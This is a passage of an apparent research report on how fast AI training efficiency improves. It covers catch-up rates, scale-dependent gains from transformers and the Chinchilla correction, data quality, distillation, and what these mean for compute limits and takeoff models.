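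Shah's remaining worry was the compute needed to run the models. The newer models are more often reasoning models, and Scher used their scores at the highest reasoning effort. Of the two Qwen models he compared, the newer one generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and the older one about 8.5 million. At the prices Scher thought most realistic, the newer model cost about 11 times as much to run. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because any one dangerous task costs little. He cites a study in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that the cost of running a model does matter for tasks that are economically useful today. The compute needed to run a model also matters for takeoff models, because it limits how much research the same chips can do.

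Shah eventually agreed that 3× a year is too low an estimate for catching up with older models. He still thought Scher's method overestimates the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks.

### A forecast for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his view, but Shah thought a bet would take too much time to settle and gave a forecast instead. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from 29 September 2025 that scored 65.9 on the index and was trained with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The question was how little compute it would take a year later to train a model that scores 65.

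| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | 12.7× |
| Scher | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20× |

After all that argument, the two forecasts are close together, and Scher said he thought 12.7× was quite likely too.

The date has passed, but nobody can settle either forecast as written because Artificial Analysis changed the index. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...*, the top score was 73 on the old version and 50 on version 4.0, released in January 2026. On version 4.1, in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model of any size reached 65. In August, Artificial Analysis revised the index and again replaced all the published scores.

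There is also no simple way to convert scores between versions. The same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B, scored 43 on version 4.0, 32 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*), and 19 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*).

A fair substitute would put the 2025 and 2026 models on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists that model at 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One could then find the least compute any model had used to score 144 by the end of September 2026, provided good compute estimates exist for the small models released that year.

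### Why the two rates can come apart

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several advantages that followers have over leaders. Researchers spread methods when they change jobs and gossip. Once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and can more easily justify the effort of copying it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, and R1 was nearly as good on some benchmarks. It took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, against a speculative estimate of $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1.

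Followers can also distil the leader's model. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for part but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Some of the catch-up rate therefore depends on a better model already existing, and catch-up would slow if leaders kept their best models private.

Frontier gains could also be larger than catch-up gains. If the returns to compute fall steeply at the frontier, the old method would need an enormous amount of compute to match a new record, which would make the frontier gain larger. Scale-dependent innovations have a similar effect. Returns clearly fall on text prediction, but Scher isn't sure how steeply they fall on practical tasks. Measurements may also understate the speed of catch-up, because few developers try to match a 2023 model with as little compute as possible, and a matching model could perhaps have been trained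 with less compute than any released one used.

Frontier progress may not continue if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute $T$ times algorithm quality $A$ until $A$ reaches $T$, then stays at $T^2$. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing unless compute also grows. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might still learn to do more with small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent, in which case catch-up would continue while the frontier stood still.

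### Which rate for which question

Catch-up is the right measure for the spread of capabilities. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses the range from 3× to 60× a year to argue that limits on training compute would become ineffective unless governments kept lowering them. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes $10^{26}$ FLOP. A developer with $10^{24}$ could reach it after 4.2 years at 3× a year, 18 months at 20×, or just over 13 months at 60×. As Scher argues, such a calculation should include distilled models, because developers will use whatever existing models they can get. It should also include models that are unusually efficient by luck, since a regulator has to worry about the least compute that could produce a capability, not the typical amount.

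The company leading a software intelligence explosion has nobody better to copy, so its rate of progress may differ from the catch-up rate. If copying and distillation accounted for half of a 16× annual catch-up rate on a log scale, the remaining software progress would be 4× a year, and a takeoff model that started from 16× would run its feedback loop twice as fast as it should. Nobody has measured how much copying and distillation contribute, and there are also reasons frontier progress might be faster than catch-up, so the size and even the direction of the correction are uncertain.

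Catch-up gains still belong in takeoff models because a leading developer can apply them to its own models. It can distil its best model into one that needs less compute to run, then run many more copies on the same chips. This increases the number of AI systems doing research without improving the best model. The size of the increase depends on inference efficiency, which Scher's trend lines don't measure.

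## Training experiments and gains that grow with scale

Released models differ in too many ways to show how much any one change contributed. Training models with old and new methods under the same conditions avoids most of this problem and the selection bias that Whitfill describes. However, this is practical only at small scale, because few people will spend a large budget on methods from 2015.

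In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency gains in image recognition by retraining most of the leading designs from 2012 to 2019 and counting the compute each had used when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The 44-fold gain that Cotra relied on came from EfficientNet, which needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much compute per pass. Small choices affected the result. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The experiment measured the gain at a single, easy level of performance, so it can't show how much the newer designs would save in much larger training runs, where most of the savings for language models seem to be.

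### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. They started with ablation experiments on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one newer component at a time with an older equivalent and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

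| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main computation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
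| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

Even these small gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build a "Retro" transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted from the separate results. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of recurrent network before transformers. They measured a 7.9-fold advantage, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

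Multiplying separate gains does sometimes give a good estimate of their combined effect. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of attention to a small model based on GPT-2. Together these changes made training 3.5 times as efficient, close to the product of their separate gains, 3.6.

### LSTMs and transformers at rising compute

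An eightfold gain is far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9 to the best results:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

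The transformer's exponent is larger, so its advantage grows with compute:

1. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs about 7 times as much compute as the transformer. (The published 7.9 comes from unrounded values.)
2. To reach 4.4, it needs about 25 times as much.
3. By the formula for a change of slope, the gain grows with $C^{1-0.067/0.093}$, or $C^{0.28}$. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.
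4. Extended to $10^{22}$ FLOP, the curves imply that a transformer could match the LSTM with several hundred times less compute.

The size of the gain depends heavily on which model's compute is held fixed. If the transformer gets $10^{22}$ FLOP, the LSTM would need several thousand times as much to match it. Gundlach and colleagues instead give the LSTM $10^{22}$ FLOP and calculate how much less the transformer needs, which gives a smaller number.

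Most other changes seem to have had little effect on the slope. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If the small difference is real, though, the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between $10^{16}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, also had little effect on the slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) supports this for a wider set of optimisers, whose exponents differed modestly at small scale but were almost identical (0.029 to 0.030) at large scale.

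### The Chinchilla correction

The other big gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on more parameters and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments and partly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

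Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation, without training any models. They assumed the equation is right and used it to find the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 rule, then how much compute the better allocation would need to reach the same loss. With $10^{23}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' equation gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

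| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the better allocation |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0× |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8× |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.4× |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3× |

The two rules nearly agree at $10^{19}$ FLOP and diverge above it, so the mistake cost little until training runs became large.

The calculation probably overstates what real developers gained, because they didn't follow the 2020 rule exactly. Under the rule, a training run of Gopher's size would have used about 720 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion. By the same equation, the gain from a better allocation is about fourfold for the actual Gopher and 13-fold for a model that followed the rule.

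### The total, and an older total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level of the long-run trend in training compute in 2023. In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold and attribute 88% of it, on a log scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. The Chinchilla correction accounts for 3.7-fold, which leaves about 340-fold for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The remaining 2.7-fold is a 1.33-fold gain from the Retro transformer's four components multiplied by an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

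The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930-fold, which still appears in the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, also uses older results, including a 91% share for the two scale-dependent changes at the compute level it assigns to 2025. The total has halved between versions, but the share has hardly changed.

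The new total of 3,360-fold works out to about 2.1× a year over 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5× a year over 2014 to 2023, the nine years that Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers. The experiments account for roughly four fifths of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or many small innovations that nobody has tested. It could also come from error in the 22,000-fold estimate, which has a very wide uncertainty range.

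### How compute growth turns into measured software progress

If this account is right, much of what the regression measured as yearly software progress came from training the same kinds of model with more compute. Suppose the transformer had been the last new idea, and developers just trained bigger transformers every year. If the transformer's exponent is $\alpha'$ and compute grows by $s$ log points a year, the reducible loss falls by $\alpha' s$ log points a year.

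Now fit the whole history, LSTMs included, with one compute exponent $\alpha$ and a time trend. The regression attributes $\alpha s$ of the yearly fall to compute and the rest to the date. Dividing the rest by $\alpha$ converts it into an efficiency rate:

$$g = \frac{\alpha' s - \alpha s}{\alpha} = \left(\frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} - 1\right)s$$

If $\alpha$ is the LSTM's exponent, $\alpha'$ is the transformer's and compute grows 4.2× a year, $g$ is 0.56 log points. The regression would then give an estimate of 1.7× a year for software improvement, even if software had not improved.

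That is close to the worst case. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that the dataset contains many models of different sizes from the years after 2018, so the regression should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The objection is partly right, because those models pull the estimated exponent towards the transformer's. But only about half the models were transformers, so a single exponent has to fall somewhere between the transformer's and the other models'. An exponent halfway between them would still produce a spurious gain of 1.3× a year.

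Benchmark studies have the same weakness. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might fall faster at $10^{25}$ FLOP than at $10^{21}$. They had too little data to test this, so they assumed the same rate at every scale.

### Two reference methods, two rates of progress

The rate of progress also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with identical software, each trained with more compute than the one before. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year because the gap widens with compute, while their advantage over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at twofold. In the table, compute grows 4.2× a year, and the initial 1,000-fold advantage over LSTMs is a made-up number.

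| Year | Training compute | Advantage over LSTMs | Advantage over dense transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 17.6 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330× | 2× |

The growth in the third column is real in the sense that anyone still using LSTMs would fall further behind each year. But a developer that already uses mixture-of-experts transformers gets only the ordinary benefit of more compute. If its compute stopped growing in year 0, its measured advantage over LSTMs would stop growing too.

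A takeoff model needs a chained comparison, which measures each year's new methods against the previous year's best at the same level of compute. In the first version's figures, the transformer improved efficiency about 91-fold at 2017 compute levels, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, and 846-fold at the level the paper assigned to 2025. A chained index would count only the 91-fold gain, because the remaining factor of about nine came from building bigger models.

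Forethought also compares progress at the compute frontier with progress at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP, again using first-version figures. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the frontier, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at the fixed scale, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so later progress at that scale has been much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

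### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM curve is the weakest part of the argument. The LSTM runs reached only about $10^{17}$ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curve five orders of magnitude beyond that. They tested how much the result depends on the difference between the two exponents by making it 25% smaller or larger. If the curves still match the losses measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, the gain ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this range is less informative because the curves no longer match the measured losses.

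A 25% error is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of the fit. The greater concern is that the LSTMs could have been trained better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings made the LSTM curve steeper, the transformer's advantage at large scale would shrink.

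The short context length probably biases the result the other way. The models saw only 128 tokens at a time, and one of the transformer's main strengths is using long contexts, so a test with longer passages might have shown a larger difference in slope.

The assumed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20-fold at $10^{20}$. These can't both be right, because in both studies the gain grows with compute, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller scale. Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold one would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold, and almost all of that total would then depend on scale.

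In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely accepts that scale-dependent innovations inflated estimates like his own. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress at 10× a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency, which he finds hard to believe because their designs are so similar. But he calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic, doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, and notes that its experiments leave out data and post-training. He also says that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't explain, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

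The experiments cover innovations up to 2023, so they don't test reasoning models or newer optimisers. They are a good reason to doubt that the 3× average for 2012 to 2023 measured a steady flow of new ideas, but a much weaker reason to doubt that software is improving quickly now.

### Small gains that shrink with scale

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit in large training runs. They classify the transformer as compute-dependent and estimate from published results, mostly on machine translation, that it gave a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain. They also tested some smaller innovations by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

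| Innovation | Their classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and faster attention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

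The results fit the classification less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The supposedly compute-independent gains fell sharply when the model roughly doubled in size. The two compute-dependent methods improved, but neither saved any training compute at either size. Multi-query attention is mainly useful for running models efficiently. The experiment also tested only two model sizes and stopped training after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. The falling gains are still a reason not to assume that savings in a small model will carry over to a large one.

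### Progress since the transformer

If the transformer and the Chinchilla correction produced most of the gain, progress in other core methods must have been slow. Byrnes estimates that these methods have become at most about 10 times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 1.3× a year. He allows a two- to threefold gain for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold for the other changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another twofold for newer techniques they didn't test. His estimate excludes better data, longer contexts, reinforcement learning and hardware-specific engineering, so it doesn't cover all software progress.

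Byrnes says that he is not an expert and wrote quickly, but he checks the estimate against a real case. Nanochat, a small open-source model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from core methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to match the total, and other combinations would match it just as well.

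Patel and Han got similar results in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They varied the recipe and the dataset separately, with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They found that improving the recipe alone, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, made training 3.7 times as efficient, or 1.24× a year.

The fastest rate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that efficiency in the contest has improved about 1.6× a year with data and model size held constant. He also found that most of the reduction in training time came from using fewer FLOP rather than using the hardware more efficiently. Progress on one small, fixed target may look faster than progress on harder problems, an objection Cotra raised about benchmarks.

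| Source | Period | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2017–2023 | Four transformer components and mixture-of-experts models | About 1.2× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Public model recipes, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP | 1.24× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Since 2018 | Core methods, by judgement | Up to about 1.3× |
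| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun | One small model with a fixed target | About 1.6× |

These estimates are much closer together than the ones based on released models. They aren't fully independent, because Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues, but Patel and Han ran their own experiment and measured benchmark scores instead of loss.

Small experiments may miss much of the value of the newer methods, though. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible. As models and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many innovations prevent that. Such an innovation might be indispensable at $10^{25}$ FLOP even if it saves no compute at $10^{19}$.

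### New evidence that designs can change the slope

The clearest recent support for scale dependence comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They asked whether changes to a modern transformer can still steepen its scaling curve, rather than repeating the LSTM comparison. Their most successful method starts training with fewer layers and adds more partway through, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and may need the extra depth only later.

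Chen and colleagues fitted separate rules for how each design's size, data and training settings should change with compute, so poor settings for the standard transformer are less likely to explain the growing model's advantage. The growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than the standard one at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 1.8 times less at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$. The second result also tested the extrapolation, because that run used eight times as much compute as any in the fit, and its loss landed on the predicted curve. They project a 2.7-fold gain at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

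This changes the slope, but only slightly. If compute grows 4.2× a year, the advantage over a standard transformer would grow by about 7% a year, compared with 63% in the LSTM example. The measured gain again depends on the reference model. The study's largest model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but its advantage over an up-to-date standard transformer was 1.8-fold. The remaining factor of 11 came from all the other changes since 2020.

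Data on released models are too noisy to show whether the slope is still changing. Mertens and colleagues tested whether extra compute raised MMLU-Pro scores more among newer models than among those released from late 2022 to autumn 2023. The estimated effect was about 20% larger in the middle period of their data than in that first period, but none of the differences between periods was statistically significant.

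### When compute stops growing

Tadepalli uses Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, extrapolated to frontier compute, as one of four measures of efficiency progress in a takeoff model. Part of that measured progress came from growing training runs and wouldn't carry over to a software intelligence explosion. Excluding it would lower both the starting rate of progress and any estimate of $r$ based on that rate.

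Forethought argues that scale dependence could also favor an explosion. If some innovations become useful only in large training runs, each increase in compute makes useful some methods that were previously worthless or too weak to notice. An explosion that began after a large build-up of compute might therefore find many unexplored improvements, and past progress at smaller scales would be a poor guide to how many. A scale-dependent method also becomes easier to discover as compute grows, because its advantage eventually becomes noticeable even in a clumsy implementation.

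How much this helps automated researchers depends on how small an experiment can be and still reveal a method that works at large scale. Chen and colleagues detected their change of slope with runs of about $10^{20}$ FLOP, a millionth of the compute in the largest training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run many experiments of that size. But an innovation that saves no compute in runs below $10^{24}$ FLOP would take far more compute to find, so researchers could test only a few ideas at a time, however many AI systems were proposing them.

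## Better data and distillation inside the measured gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, so they can't say how much of the efficiency gain came from better training data. Most estimates count better data as software progress, since a compute-equivalent gain is the same size whether it comes from a new optimiser or from filtering out low-quality web pages.

In a scaling law, better data has the same effect as more data. If each token teaches $q$ times as much as a token from some reference dataset, the data term becomes

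$$\frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}}$$

Doubling $q$ gives the same loss with half the tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so the compute also halves if the model stays the same size. The change then looks exactly like a twofold algorithmic improvement.

Developers can raise $q$ by filtering out pages that teach little or changing the mixture to include more code or textbooks. They can also pay experts to write material. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to imitate (Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026). Developers can produce synthetic data by having one model write or reword text for another, or they can distil a stronger model. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, which are tasks, such as rebuilding a real piece of software, with an automatic check on whether the model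 succeeded.

The line between data and algorithms isn't sharp. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that environments were useless until somebody worked out how to do reinforcement learning with them, so nobody can divide the resulting gain cleanly between data and algorithms.

These gains also took more resources than it appears, because the formula $6ND$ covers only the arithmetic of training the final model. It leaves out the bankers' wages and the compute that other models used to write the training text.

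### Why perplexity can't compare datasets

A model's perplexity depends on the test text as well as on the model. If a developer tests each model on text held out from its own training data, a model trained on one endlessly repeated sentence would score perfectly but be useless. Testing every model on the same text instead favors models whose training data resembles that text.

OpenAI recently published a comparison of the second type, which measures loss on text from its own codebase for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The scores are comparable with each other, but the faster fall could come from more compute, better algorithms or more code in the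 training data.

Researchers who compare datasets therefore use benchmarks, which have a milder version of the same problem. The Pile, a 2020 dataset, added scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code to ordinary web text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found that it did much worse than an older dataset of web pages alone. They think this is because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, which patents do little to help with. A programming test might well have reversed the result.

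### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that much of what they call algorithmic progress is really data progress. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this the best argument he knows for giving data most of the credit.

Millidge's evidence is mostly about what developers do. They used to train on largely uncurated web pages, and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also pay a lot for it. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Millidge also compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far more capable despite having a nearly identical design, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training data.

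This makes it plausible that data plays a large role, but doesn't show how large. Developers would also pay for data that made their models more useful in some profession, even if it did little for efficiency in general. Qwen3 had more and better data than Llama 2, so part of its advantage is ordinary scaling. As a cleaner test, Millidge suggested holding compute fixed and training models with both old and new methods on both old and new datasets.

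### Controlled comparisons

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a contest for datasets, known as DCLM. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, train a model with a fixed recipe and test it on 53 tasks. The organisers ran 416 experiments to provide a baseline. Their best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, and human judgements of quality were of limited use. Changing the details of the filter moved the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 35% to 44%.

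Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold efficiency gain for the resulting dataset and say that most older web datasets in the study were within a factor of three of each other. A threefold gain spread over 2012 to 2023 would be only 1.1× a year.

The headline figures from Li and colleagues are a bit lower than tenfold. Their model matched Llama 3 8B's average on the 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute, and beat Llama 2 7B on MMLU with 7 times less. But Meta's models differed in training recipe as well as data, so these comparisons aren't controlled. Meta also trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-efficient for a model of that size, to get a small model that takes little compute to run. The last few trillion tokens probably added little, which makes a model whose training stopped earlier look efficient by comparison.

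Patel and Han came much closer to the experiment Millidge had suggested, since they varied the recipe and the dataset separately. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one made training 12 times as efficient (1.51× a year), while changing the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from scrapes of the whole web, and its creators had trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

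This is good evidence for Millidge's view, but the split is less clear than the two figures suggest. If the gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe and dataset together would be 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, which is only about 15-fold over six years. The share of the gain attributed to data therefore depends on which change is made first.

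| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from the recipe | Data's share, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, then new recipe | 12× | 1.25× | 92% |
| New recipe, then new data | 4× | 3.7× | 52% |

Averaging the two orders gives data about 72% of the gain.

The share could be smaller in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has so little capacity, whereas a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget would have to repeat the same pages many times. The share could also be larger, because their datasets were mostly different selections from the same web crawl. They didn't test synthetic data, expert-written material or reinforcement-learning environments, where much of the recent effort has gone.

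### Nanochat and GPT-2

Nanochat is a small model that matches GPT-2 for about a 600th of the cost. In his breakdown of that reduction, Byrnes attributes more to data than to any other single factor. The seven-year gains in the table are his guesses.

| Factor | Gain over seven years | Gain per year | Share, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Core methods | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
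| Hardware-specific optimisation | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 2.49× | 100% |

The hardware figure has some outside support, since Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 30% a year. The other figures are much rougher. One commenter doubted the optimisation figure because GPT-2 was trained on Google's TPU chips, which are known for wasting little of their capacity. If optimisation saved nothing and the guesses for hardware and methods are right, better data would have to account for a 20-fold gain instead of 8-fold.

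Most of this report's estimates are in FLOP, while the 600-fold saving is in dollars. Part of that saving comes from cheaper hardware and busier chips, which don't reduce the FLOP needed. Excluding them leaves a 40-fold saving from methods and data, or 1.69× a year, close to the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured. Data accounts for 56% of the 40-fold saving.

Byrnes says he would be shocked if better data weren't a major factor. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational pages. The two are compared on reasoning and knowledge tasks, where educational pages should help most. Training nanochat on a copy of GPT-2's dataset would show how much the educational pages help.

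### The teacher's compute

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. In one common form of distillation, a smaller student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave to every possible token, so it learns more from each token. Analysts usually count the student's training compute but not the teacher's.

In a hypothetical example, a student with 7 billion parameters learns from 280 billion tokens and a teacher the size of Chinchilla. We assume, for illustration, that ordinary training would need $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to produce an equally good model. The efficiency gain depends on which compute the analyst counts.

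| Costs included | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 4.2× |
| Also running the teacher on every token | $5.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.0× |
| Also training the teacher | $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.08× |

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training in models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a level of compute that rose with the size of the student. If a developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training was better.

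The usual historical example is DistilBERT, a language model that Hugging Face distilled from Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) supports the 97%, reporting a score of 77.0 on a set of language tests, compared with BERT's 79.5, with 40% fewer parameters. But the 3% seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT. DistilBERT trained on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and the paper compares this with RoBERTa's 1,024 chips for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours. It gives no training compute figure for BERT itself.

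Sanh and colleagues also initialized DistilBERT by copying every other layer from BERT. Its score would have been 3.7 points lower had it started with random values, so some of the saving came directly from compute already used to train BERT. Even with the right figure for BERT, 97% of the performance for a fraction of the compute wouldn't be a compute-equivalent gain. Calculating that gain would require knowing how much compute ordinary training needs to score 77.0, which may be a lot less than BERT used.

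With newer models, the compute saved by distillation varies greatly between benchmarks. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. One of the Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives about 25%. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

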